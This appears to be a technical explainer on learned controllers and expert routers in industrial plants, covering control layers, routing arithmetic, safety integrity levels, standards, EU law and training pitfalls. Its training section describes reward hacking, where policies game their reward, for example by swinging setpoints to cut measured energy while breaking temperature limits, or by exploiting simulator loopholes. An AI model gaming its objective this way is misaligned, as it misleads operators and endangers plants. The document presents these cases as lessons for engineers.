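# Expert routing and learned controllers in industrial plants: how they fail and how they are assured

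## How plants are controlled, and where learned controllers and expert routers fit

Process plants, such as refineries, chemical works and the cooling plants of large buildings, make their products by moving fluids and heat around. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for opening the valves and setting the pumps, and they can explain what each term in a rule is for. No one writes a learned controller's rule, which comes from training on recorded data or in a simulator. Some learned models also contain a router, a component that scores several specialised sub-networks (the experts) on each input and picks the few that will act. How much harm a learned controller or router can do depends first on where it sits in the plant.

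### From the valve up

Instruments form the lowest level of plant control. A sensor and its transmitter turn a pressure, temperature or flow into a signal, and a controller reads the signal and sends a command to a valve, pump or heater. Lundteigen (2026) calls this chain an instrument loop in *Introductory Topics*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

The rule inside the controller is usually PID, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Suppose a tank should sit at 80 °C and the thermometer reads 76. The setpoint, or target value, is 80, the error e is 4, and the command u to the heater is

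u = b + K · ( e + (1/T) ∫ e dt + D · de/dt )

where b is the heater's normal output and K, T and D are numbers that an engineer tunes. The first term pushes in proportion to the present error. The integral adds up past error and goes on pushing until none is left. The derivative reacts to how fast the error is changing, and many loops do without it. The chemical process in *OperAItor* (2026), a study of AI agents that help a plant recover from faults, has eight such PI loops, each with a deadband, a small range of error that the loop ignores.

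A PID loop uses one measurement to adjust one device, which works badly when the variables in a process strongly affect one another. In a distillation column, for example, adding heat at the bottom changes the purity of the product at the top. Model predictive control (MPC) handles this coupling with a mathematical model of the process. At each step it predicts the effects of various sequences of moves, finds the best sequence that respects the limits, makes only the first move, then measures again and repeats the process. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), MPC outperformed PID control of the product compositions in all five scenarios on a simulated column, with an aggregate score of 0.122 against 0.836 (lower is better). But that MPC relies on a linear approximation around each operating point, and the paper suggests that a supervisor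 could help by revising the targets when the plant's behavior departs from that approximation.

In the full control stack that *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes, an economic optimiser picks the best operating point, MPC steers the plant towards it, and the PID layer carries out the moves within seconds. Supervisory control means choosing setpoints and switching equipment on or off, while the conventional loops underneath make the fast adjustments. Learning can support any of these layers, and can replace the optimiser or the MPC. A component that only picks setpoints from an approved range can still do damage. *OperAItor* points out that the range limits what an operator or agent may request, but does not guarantee that the plant stays within safe limits on its way to the setpoint.

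All this software runs on industrial computers. A programmable logic controller originally ran one stand-alone system, while a distributed control system coordinates controllers across a whole site. Lundteigen notes that this distinction has faded. The operators' screens sit above the controllers, and a network for data storage, optimisation and technical support sits above the screens. Replacing the control system of a large, complex plant can cost several hundred million Norwegian kroner, and an installation typically lasts 15 to 20 years, so a learned controller will usually have to connect to equipment that wasn't designed for it.

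People are part of the control system too. According to Lundteigen's *Control Rooms, Alarm and Utility Systems* (2026), a typical control room has at least two or three operators. They follow trends, adjust setpoints and answer alarms, and they work with field operators, who have prevented many accidents by seeing, hearing or smelling a problem. Control room operators have limited attention. At Elkem's silicon works in Bremanger, Norway, the old control rooms produced 5,000 alarms a day before a redesign cut the number to below 140.

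The safety instrumented system is deliberately kept separate from the normal controls, with its own sensors, logic and valves. Most of the time it only monitors the plant, but if the pressure in a vessel passes a threshold known as "high-high", for example, it closes a shutdown valve whatever the normal controls are doing. The separation matters because the safety system may have to respond to a failure of the normal controls, and if the two shared a computer, one fault could disable both. Standards grade each safety function by a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, according to how often it may fail dangerously. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, foresee AI inside a safety function only in rare cases, which leaves the normal controls as the usual place for a learned component.

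### Reliability and safety

Reliability means that something keeps doing its job. Safety means that it does no harm or, more carefully, "freedom from unacceptable risk". *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) takes this definition from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Reliability and safety often go together and are easy to confuse.

A shutdown valve can make a plant safer but less reliable. Engineers commonly fit the valve with a spring that closes it when the power fails. In an oil and gas plant this is normally the right outcome, because stopping the flow keeps a dangerous situation from getting worse. But power also fails when nothing dangerous is happening, and then the plant stops unnecessarily. A valve that stayed open during a power cut would avoid these stops but give less protection.

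Stopping a plant is sometimes unsafe. Some chemical reactions have to run to completion because interrupting them risks a runaway, and a nuclear plant must keep its cooling water moving. A learned controller that shuts everything down whenever it is unsure could be dangerous in such a plant.

### A policy learned by trial and error

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, which trains them by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a process whose state is two measurements, temperature and concentration. The actions include "high coolant flow" and "high reactant feed". Each action leads to a new state, but not always the expected one. In the example, high coolant flow lowers the temperature nine times out of ten,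 and one time in ten a disturbance leaves it unchanged. Each step also brings a penalty for being off target or using energy, and the reward is the negative of that penalty.

The policy is the function that takes in the state and returns an action. Suppose a reactor is 3 degrees too hot, and the reward is minus the distance from the target in degrees, minus 1 more whenever the coolant runs high. Running the coolant high might bring the reactor to 1 degree off, for a reward of −2, while doing nothing might let it drift to 4 degrees off, for a reward of −4. After enough trials the policy favours the coolant. In practice, training adds up the rewards over many steps, so an action whose benefit comes only later still gets credit. Because the policy is a rule for every state rather than a fixed sequence of actions, it can respond to the new state if a disturbance undoes the first action.

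Bloor and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning does not inherently track setpoints without a lasting offset, or guarantee that the loop of controller and plant is stable. Control engineers take both properties for granted in older methods.

A learned policy can adjust the tuning parameters of an existing PID loop, choose setpoints for conventional loops, or drive the valves directly. Electronic Design's *“Reinforcement Learning” Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* describes direct control as rarely acceptable in safety-critical industry, where most real systems are hybrids. Still, learned controllers have reached real equipment. In one case surveyed by Bloor and colleagues, a team trained a policy to imitate a PID controller for the acidity of open photobioreactors (tanks that grow microorganisms in light), then fine-tuned it daily on the real process. In another,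 a team trained a temperature controller for an industrial distillation column on historical records, then refined it online. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how ENEOS Materials brought a chemical plant to autonomous operation. Learned controllers have a longer record in buildings, but *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 104 papers on heating and cooling systems and found limited adoption outside research.

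### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts combines the outputs of N sub-networks in a weighted sum:

f(x) = Σ Gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the input, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and Gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives that output. This way of combining experts dates from the early 1990s. The router is often the simplest part of the model. It computes a linear score for each expert, sᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ, where training sets wᵢ and bᵢ. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one: Gᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

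*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) distinguishes dense gating, in which every expert contributes, from sparse gating, in which only the k experts with the highest scores do. These are also called soft mixing and sparse, or top-k, routing. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) describes a top-k rule that keeps the k largest weights, sets the rest to zero and rescales the kept weights to add up to one. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, give a version that discards the lower scores before the softmax instead of after it. Both versions produce the same final weights for the same scores.

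An invented example with three experts shows why the choice matters for a valve. A reactor has one expert for start-up, one for steady running and one for shutdown, and each proposes an opening for the coolant valve. The router reads the temperature T and the feed flow F, both on a scale from 0 to 1. At T = 0.5 and F = 0.4 the sums come out like this:

| Expert | Score | Value | Soft weight | Top-2 weight | Top-1 weight | Proposed opening |
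|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 4 − 2T − 2.5F | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 1 | 20% |
| Steady running | 2T + 2F | 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0 | 60% |
| Shutdown | 1 − 2.5F | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| **Valve opening** | | | **42%** | **38%** | **20%** | |

When the temperature rises slightly, from 0.5 to 0.6, the start-up score falls to 1.8 and the steady-running score rises to 2.0. Soft mixing moves the valve from 42% to 46% and top-2 routing moves it from 38% to 42%, but top-1 routing moves it from 20% to 60%.

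Top-2 routing avoids the jump only because it keeps the same two experts selected. If the shutdown expert overtook one of them, the valve could jump under top-2 routing too. The routing margin is the quantity to watch. It is the gap between the score of the last expert selected and that of the first one left out, and at the starting point it is 0.2 for top-1 and 1.8 for top-2. Repeated jumps can destabilise a plant even when each expert is sound on its own.

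In language models, the jumps are worth accepting because experts that the router leaves out don't have to run, which saves computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion of them on any one token (a word or piece of a word). With three small experts on a reactor, the saving is negligible. A better reason to accept the jumps there is that soft mixing always gives every expert some weight. In the table, the shutdown expert, which calls for full cooling, still has a weight of 7% during ordinary running.

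### Where routing turns up in control

Plants have deployed learned controllers, but searches in late 2026 found no published account of a working plant that uses a sparse router. A vendor could be running one without saying so. Routing does come close to industrial use in other ways.

One way expert routers enter the control room is through assistants and agents built on language models that contain them. Qwen3-30B-A3B routes each token to 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, and GPT-OSS-20B routes each token to 4 of 32 in each of its 24 layers. *OperAItor* and the distillation study both let agents above conventional control request new setpoints, so a routing error in an agent's language model could, in principle, lead to a bad setpoint. But these routers sort tokens, and there is no reason to expect their experts to correspond to a plant's operating modes, which are regimes with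 their own dynamics, limits or available actions.

Robot policies are a second route. *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts* (2026) cites walking robots whose experts specialise in skills such as running or jumping. *CMoE* (2026) uses soft mixing to move a humanoid robot over changing terrain. In *MoRE* (2026), the router picks an expert to predict how a rigid or soft object will move when a robot handles it. The evaluation directly checks whether the router picked the right expert, over 50 random trials in each of three kinds of task. *MoRI* (2026) schedules between an expert trained by reinforcement learning and one trained by imitation learning, partly according to how much the experts' actions vary.

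Controllers whose experts cover different dynamics come closest to plant control. *SAC-MoE* (D'Souza, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) puts a top-k router inside a reinforcement-learning policy for systems that switch abruptly between modes, such as a racing car that runs from dry asphalt onto a wet patch. The policy is not given the current surface, so the experts have to specialise without labels. In simulated racing and legged locomotion, it did up to six times better than the alternatives in unfamiliar environments. The router chose different experts for very different modes and similar experts for similar modes, which is a looser division than the one expert per mode that an engineer might hope for.

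Soft mixing is common in this group. *Feedback-Guided DNN-Based Controller Fusion for Robust Fixed-Parameter Active Noise Control* (2026) blends several ready-made noise-cancelling filters and applies new weights one sample later, so that no output depends on weights computed from itself. Agyei and Sarhadi (2026), in *Generalist AI Control*, trained one network with three experts to imitate conventional controllers on 25 simulated systems, including a chemical reactor, coupled tanks and a heated building zone. The network requires a tag that identifies the system and cannot handle systems it was not trained on. In a five-expert version, one expert took 98% of the weight on a Boeing 747 model, so soft mixing can come very close to selection. Cutting the three experts to one raised the error on a small quadrotor from 0.059 to 3.98, but it also shrank the network, so the comparison does not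 isolate the value of routing. The quadrotor was the only physical machine in the study; the reactor, tanks and building zone were only simulated.

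## Deciding what the AI component may control and which rules apply

A plant's owner has to decide how much a learned controller may do before asking how well it performs. That decision determines which standards and laws apply and how much evidence the owner will need. It usually matters more than the component's internal design. For example, a router with three experts that only displays suggestions on a screen can do less harm than a simple network that moves a valve.

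### Four levels of authority

For example, a reactor might need to stay at 80 °C, cooled by water running through a jacket around it. A conventional control loop adjusts the water valve, and a separate shutdown system cuts off the feed if the temperature reaches 95 °C.

At the lowest level, the model only advises. It reads plant data and might suggest to the operator that running at 78 °C would save energy. The owner can try this early, on a read-only copy of the data, and a bad suggestion has no effect until somebody acts on it. But the advice still has to be worth the operators' attention, which is hard to achieve when the model warns of rare faults. Suppose a fault is present in 1 check out of 1,000, and the model catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of healthy checks. In 1,000 checks it will raise about eleven alarms, ten of them false, and operators will soon learn to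 ignore it.

If the model can change the temperature target itself, it doesn't have to wait for the operator and can make small adjustments all night. The conventional loop still moves the valve, and software outside the model can refuse any target outside, say, 76 to 82 °C. The owner can then examine the range instead of the network. If the plant stays safe under every sequence of targets that the limits allow, the model's inner workings matter much less. That is hard to show for every sequence. As *OperAItor* pointed out, a safe target doesn't guarantee a safe path to it, so the owner should also limit how fast the target may move.

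Direct actuation makes sense where there is no conventional loop worth keeping. ENEOS Materials, for instance, used it for a task that its operators had been doing by hand. A model that moves the valves can also coordinate several at once. But without a well-understood loop between the model and the process, the owner has to show that the two are stable together, including when a command arrives late or a sensor sticks.

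At the highest level, the model is part of the shutdown system and has to detect dangerous events that the other safeguards failed to prevent. An owner might consider this because some hazards have no simple measurement. A thermometer is enough to detect that a reactor is too hot, but detecting that a person has walked under a moving crane may take a camera and a trained network. Good performance in normal operation is weak evidence that the model will work in an emergency. The owner has to show that the probability of the model failing when it is needed is below the very low numerical limit set by safety standards.

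### Safety integrity levels

The numbers come from IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), better known as IEC 61508. It is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and industries such as process manufacturing have their own standards based on it. Each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs) has two bands, one for functions the plant needs at most once a year, such as most emergency shutdowns, and one for functions it needs more often or all the time.

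| SIL | Chance of failing when needed (once a year or less) | Dangerous failures per hour (more often, or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

To show with 95% confidence that a learned component meets these figures, a tester needs about 3/p independent tests in a row without a failure, where p is the highest allowed probability that the component fails when the plant needs it. A component that fails with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n such tests, and this chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. The upper limit of SIL 1 therefore takes 29 tests without a failure, SIL 2 takes 299 and SIL 3 takes 2,995. For a function in continuous use, even SIL 1 takes about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without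 a dangerous failure. The tests also have to resemble real emergencies, and testing has to start again whenever the model is retrained.

Engineers usually prove a conventional shutdown function differently, by adding up the known failure rates of the sensor, the logic unit and the valve. For software, which doesn't wear out, they rely on a strict development process to keep mistakes out of the design. A trained network has no long record of failure rates and no human-written rule for a reviewer to check.

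A learned controller can also raise the risk even when it is outside the safety system. Suppose the reactor's shutdown function fails 1 time in 200, which is within SIL 2. If the old controls let the temperature run away once every ten years, the shutdown function will fail to stop a runaway about once in 2,000 years. If a learned controller causes a runaway every two years, that will happen about once in 400 years, even though the shutdown system is unchanged.

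### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report engineers know as TR 5469, gives an example of how to sort AI components by these risks. It sorts a component by how well engineers can assure the technology and, separately, by how the component affects safety. The report is guidance and sets no requirements. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

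A technology is in Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards. It is in Class II if those standards cover only part of the work but engineers can cover the rest with extra methods, such as additional verification. It is in Class III if no known methods would cover the rest. One component can span several classes. The ordinary C++ code that runs a neural network can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

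The usage levels run from A to D:

| Level | Where the AI is |
|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, but without automatic decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Only in the development of the safety system, for a function that can decide automatically |
| B2 | Only in the development of the safety system, for a function that can't decide automatically |
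| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it because of segregation and control of its behaviour |

At Level D, existing safety concepts are enough for every class. At Levels A1 to C, they are enough for Class I, but Class II needs a further set of requirements. TR 5469 offers no way to make Class III acceptably safe at those levels, because in 2024 its committee knew of no methods that would reduce the risk enough. It also allows a component to keep learning in operation only at Level D, and requires training to end during development at every other level.

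An advisory model that reads a copy of the plant data and forecasts when a pump will need maintenance fits Level D, whatever its class. The same model would move to Level C if it forecast maintenance for the shutdown valve, since a bad forecast could leave a worn valve in service. A model that advises on reactor temperatures can also fall under Level C if operators follow its advice out of habit, because its errors then affect the plant through their actions.

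Level C is the safer classification for a supervisory controller behind a conventional shutdown system, although it might seem to be Level D because it has no connection to the shutdown logic. The report's example of Level C is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act, as happened in the runaway calculation. A reinforcement-learning policy that is a large network nobody can verify is in Class III, which has no recognised route at Level C.

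The owner can try to bring the policy into Class II with a smaller network and more verification. If the policy contains a sparse router, the verification has to cover both the experts and the boundaries where the selected experts change. Alternatively, the owner can make the case for Level D by limiting the setpoints tightly and designing the shutdown system to handle a bad controller. IEC 61508 already takes a similar approach. It doesn't let engineers claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years) for an ordinary control system unless they develop that system to safety standards too. For a new learned controller, one runaway a year would be a more careful assumption. If the risk is still acceptable at that rate, the controller can do little to increase it.

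A neural network inside the shutdown logic is at Level A1 if it can trip the plant, or A2 if it only checks a sensor's health. A small network with a few bounded inputs might reach Class II, because engineers can check its output over the whole input range. A large network that reads camera images would probably be in Class III.

### IEC 61508's third edition

The 2010 edition, which is still the published one, treats AI as a way for a control system to correct its own faults, and recommends against that use from SIL 2 upwards. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that this advice doesn't apply to AI that is part of the normal design, since such AI isn't a response to a fault. Even if that's right, the edition has no method for assuring a trained model.

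The third edition would bring AI into scope. The draft of Part 1 that BSI, the British standards body, posted for comment in 2025 covered Class I software outright, and Class II only together with the extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a new specification that builds on TR 5469. The draft left out Class III software, although a note allowed engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs it. However, the scope of BSI's draft of Part 3, the software part, appeared to include Class III as well, though the sentence that suggested this had words missing.

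National committees finished voting on the final draft on 13 November 2026. Two days later the catalogue still listed it as in development, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC's summary of changes to Part 1 mentions a clarification about AI in the scope and refers readers to outside guidance. It doesn't repeat the condition on Class II, so anyone relying on the draft wording should check it against the published text. The summary for Part 3 lists a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems and new requirements for regression testing (repeating old tests after a change). Regression testing is especially relevant to trained models because retraining to fix one behaviour can spoil another.

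ISO/IEC TS 22440 is at an earlier stage. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page describes Part 1 as setting requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and for AI used as a development tool. Part 3, which gives worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. If the third edition keeps the condition on Class II, it could be published before some of the documents it depends on.

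### European law

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) notes that the European version of IEC 61508 isn't a harmonised standard, so following it doesn't give a product the legal presumption of conformity. A manufacturer can still use it as supporting evidence.

The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but they need a notified body for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and for machines that have such systems built in. A notified body is an independent assessor approved by a member state. It examines a sample design, approves the manufacturer's whole quality system or checks the individual unit.

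The regulation also requires a machine with a self-evolving control system to stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in advance, and the machine may not learn to exceed them if that could create a hazard. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. These requirements clearly apply to a component that keeps learning at the plant. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" also covers a network frozen before delivery, so a manufacturer of one would benefit from asking a notified body early. The regulation is about machines with moving parts, so it fits a compressor or a robot better than a distillation column.

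The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI that is a safety component of a machine that needs outside assessment. The Act's definition of a safety component, as adopted in 2024, includes components whose malfunction would endanger people or property, even if they perform no safety function. The 2024 text set 2 August 2027 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should plan by the date in the current consolidated text.

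### The joint guidance for operators

Standards and product laws mostly address those who design and sell equipment. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published voluntary guidance for the companies that run it, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance has four principles.

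Under "Understand AI", an operating company should learn how models fail and train its staff to handle those failures. One recommended exercise is to check a model's output against an independent source, such as a vibration sensor or a person's own senses. Staff should also keep practising manual operation, since they will need it when the model is down.

Under the second principle, a company should check whether an established technology would meet the plant's needs before choosing AI, then set measurable goals. In the guidance's made-up example, a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the company wants 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. Vendors should disclose what AI their products contain, and customers should be able to switch it off. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network over designs that give an AI service standing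 access to the network.

The third principle, on governance, is that the company should assign responsibilities and audit the system regularly. The company should test the model away from production first, then in realistic setups with real control hardware, before using it in the plant. It should also define the level of performance below which control returns to a non-AI system.

The last principle is about oversight and failing safely. Operators should keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, and make sure the AI's actions can be told apart from those of people and other machines. They should write down how to bypass or replace the model, and add its failures to their emergency plans.

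The agencies advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. A person can approve each change when a supervisory controller adjusts a setpoint every half hour, but not when a controller moves a valve every second. At that speed, "human in the loop" can only mean that somebody watches the process and can take over, which is much weaker protection. The agencies are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". That would rule out giving safety decisions to the language-model agents in *OperAItor* and the distillation study, however well their routers work.

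### Should machine learning be part of a safety function?

Myklebust and colleagues expected this only in rare cases, and there is a good argument for making it rarer still, because safety functions act in unusual conditions, where training data is scarcest. TR 5469 warns that repeated exposure to common cases can steer a model away from rare but real ones. A plant can run for years without the runaway that its shutdown system is designed to stop, so the model may have to learn about runaways entirely from simulation. A pressure switch needs no such examples because it trips at a set pressure, and a technician can test it in an afternoon.

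The methods of proof are also immature. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a review of the research, found no strong connection between methods for testing neural networks and standards such as IEC 61508. It found that the standard's main testing activities still make sense for networks, so the gap was in the techniques for carrying them out. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) still described a gap between AI methods and conventional good practice. It recommends caution where the consequences are severe and uncertain, and calls for other kinds of safety argument to fill the gap.

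One such argument treats the model's mistakes statistically. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* proposes giving the model a share of the failure budget that engineers normally reserve for random hardware faults. If a shutdown function may fail 1 time in 100, for example, the model might get half of that, or 1 in 200. A frozen network can give the same output every time for the same input, so its errors aren't random in themselves, but the situations that trigger them arrive unpredictably, so a failure rate can still make sense. Showing that the model meets the 1 in 200 limit is difficult because it takes about 600 representative tests without a failure, and in many plants nobody knows what a representative emergency looks like.

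The case for using machine learning is strongest where the alternative is no protection. If no ordinary instrument can detect a hazard, a network that catches nine cases out of ten is worth having. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three designs, from a draft of TR 5469, that compensate for a model's weaknesses. A simple non-AI backup can take over when a detector finds unsafe conditions, or a supervisor can restrict the model to a safe set of actions. Where neither is possible, several models can vote. Voting is the weakest of the three unless the models differ substantially. Two detectors that each miss one emergency in ten would both miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes were independent, but if they learned from the same data, they could miss the same one in ten. Egawa and Mariani therefore suggest using different teams, training data,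 sensors and hardware.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the model is added to a conventional safety function and the owner claims no credit for it in the SIL calculation. The conventional function then meets the target alone, and the model can trip the plant but can't prevent a trip. The model's missed detections add no harm, but its false alarms can where an unnecessary shutdown is itself dangerous, so even this arrangement needs a limit on how often they may occur. The model would add little for the overheating reactor, because a thermometer already measures the hazard directly. It would be much more useful for a leak that shows up on a camera long before any gas detector responds.

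## Training a learned controller and testing it before it touches the plant

Engineers introduce many of a learned controller's faults before it runs, when they choose what it measures, what it can do, what it is rewarded for, what it learns from and how often it acts. Two projects that reached real equipment illustrate the effects of these choices. A team at the Technical University of Darmstadt trained a controller in a simulator, then ran it on the heating network of a research factory. DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane had no good simulator, so they trained theirs on data from the chillers (machines that make cold water for air conditioning) at two large sites.

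### Measurements and actions

The Darmstadt network supplies heat to production machines and to the factory building. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, a boiler makes only heat, and a storage tank lets the controller make heat before it is needed. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), the controller reads three temperatures per tank, the heat and electricity demand, current energy prices, and which equipment is running. Hot water sits on top of cold, so three thermometers can't show exactly how much heat a tank holds. The controller also gets no forecasts of demand or prices, because many factories don't have them, so it has little reason to wait for a cheaper hour.

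Adding every available signal can also cause problems, because a model with little data can mistake coincidences for real patterns. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports that the chiller team kept 50 of 176 measurements. The team also found stuck sensors, sudden jumps, and sensors whose units didn't match the limits that referred to them. Mismatched units are easy to introduce and hard to notice. A limit of 45 °F on the water temperature is about 7 °C, but software that reads the 45 as Celsius will allow water far too warm for cooling.

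The actions need as much care. Each device in the Darmstadt network has an on/off signal and a continuous setpoint. The setpoint does nothing while the device is off, so many different commands have the same effect. The team cut the choice to three options for each of four devices, giving 81 combinations. This made operation steadier but may have excluded the best solution. The team then used action masking, which removes forbidden options before the policy chooses. The masking kept each heat and power unit running for at least three hours once it had started. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025), a benchmark study of industrial control, recommends masking for actions that are impossible or unsafe.

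The rules that limit a controller's actions can also be wrong. The chiller controller chose 12 settings, subject to 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later observations, such as temperatures and flows. The facility managers could tell at a glance when a situation was wrong, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some of their rules conflicted, which at times left no permitted action. The team noticed because the controller produced no output. They found other mistakes by comparing it with the old controller, which sometimes took sensible actions that the new rules prohibited.

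Even a permitted action may not happen as commanded. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) points out that robot simulators often model motors as delivering the commanded force instantly. The same assumption would be risky for a valve that takes 30 seconds to open. A policy trained only on instant valves could get no immediate response, open the valve further and overshoot.

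### The reward

Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour nobody wanted. The Darmstadt team added the costs of gas, electricity and maintenance to penalties for low temperatures, start-ups and short running times. Low temperatures, unlike gas, have no market price, so the team had to judge how heavily to penalise them. It used the existing rule-based controller as a reference to keep the weights realistic.

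Small changes in such a weight can have large effects. Suppose that each degree below the target temperature saves a heating network 5 cents an hour and incurs a penalty of 4 cents an hour. Each degree then yields a net saving of 1 cent an hour, so the best policy is to run as cold as the limits allow. If the penalty rises to 6 cents, the best policy is to hold the target exactly. Penalizing the square of the shortfall avoids this sudden change. If a shortfall of d degrees saves 5d and incurs a penalty of 4d², the best value of d is 5/8, and it changes gradually with the weight.

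Bloor and colleagues warn that the usual way of adding constraints to reinforcement learning satisfies them only on average, which isn't enough for most engineering systems. A reactor could overheat for one hour in a hundred and still have an excellent average.

Reward hacking means collecting reward in a way that defeats its purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases in which the reward is wrong from cases in which the training environment has a loophole, though the two overlap. The two kinds need different repairs. If a policy lets a building go cold to save gas, the engineers have to change the reward, but they have to fix the simulation if the policy stores heat for weeks because the simulated tank never loses any.

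In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026), researchers planted a fault in a simulated data-centre cooling agent that made it swing its setpoints back and forth. This lowered the energy use that the reward measured at each instant, but broke temperature limits that applied over several steps. The reward alone wouldn't reveal such a fault, because the fault raises it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore advises engineers to log the real task measures separately. A reward that climbs while those measures stay flat or get worse is a warning sign.

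### Simulator or plant data

In a simulator, a policy can practise for thousands of days and make dangerous mistakes without harming anyone. But no simulator matches the plant exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes this mismatch, the reality gap, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well one policy does in the two settings:

G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

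Here π is the policy and J is its expected performance. G can be small even if the simulator is imperfect. A bad model of a pump doesn't matter if the policy never uses that pump. But a small error can matter a lot if it makes an action look better than it is, because training will steer the policy towards that action.

*Physical AI* (2026), which is about robots, sorts the possible mismatches between simulation and reality into three kinds: the simulated dynamics are wrong, the training conditions don't cover the real ones, or the simulation counts something as a success that wouldn't be one in reality. Feedback makes all three worse, because one bad move takes the machine into an unfamiliar state, where its next move is worse, and the errors compound.

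Engineers often vary the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact value. This helps if they're unsure how much heat a pipe loses, but not if the pipe is missing from the model. Bloor and colleagues likewise distinguish uncertainty within a model from doubt about whether its structure is right. Another common problem is training data that leaves out some seasons. One of the faults planted in the data-centre study was an agent trained on summer weather that then had to work in winter.

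Plant data has no simulator error, but it contains only what somebody has already tried. That limitation caused the chiller team's worst problem. One compromise is a digital twin, a simulator continually corrected with live sensor data. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) run candidate policies in such a twin and have experts review them before they act on a data centre's cooling. They report energy savings of up to 4.09% over conventional control. However, a policy can pass the test in the twin by exploiting an error that the twin and the training simulator share.

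Most published results come only from simulation. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, reviewed 28 control studies and found that 18 had tested only in simulation, while five had reached physical hardware or a production facility. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the counts are approximate.

### The time step

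The Darmstadt controller acts every 180 seconds and the chiller controller every five minutes. A controller with a long interval between actions can miss fast events, and the Darmstadt team didn't check whether 180 seconds was short enough. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning after deployment, sampling rates and delays often differ between the simulator and the real system.

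A short time step can also make the policy undervalue later savings. Most reinforcement learning discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward n steps away by γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. A day contains 480 steps of 180 seconds. With γ = 0.99, a saving a day away counts for 0.8% of the same saving now, so training barely rewards the policy for storing heat overnight. With 15-minute steps, the same γ gives that saving a weight of 38%. Engineers who shorten the step therefore have to raise γ. At 180 seconds, γ = 0.999 gives a weight of 62%.

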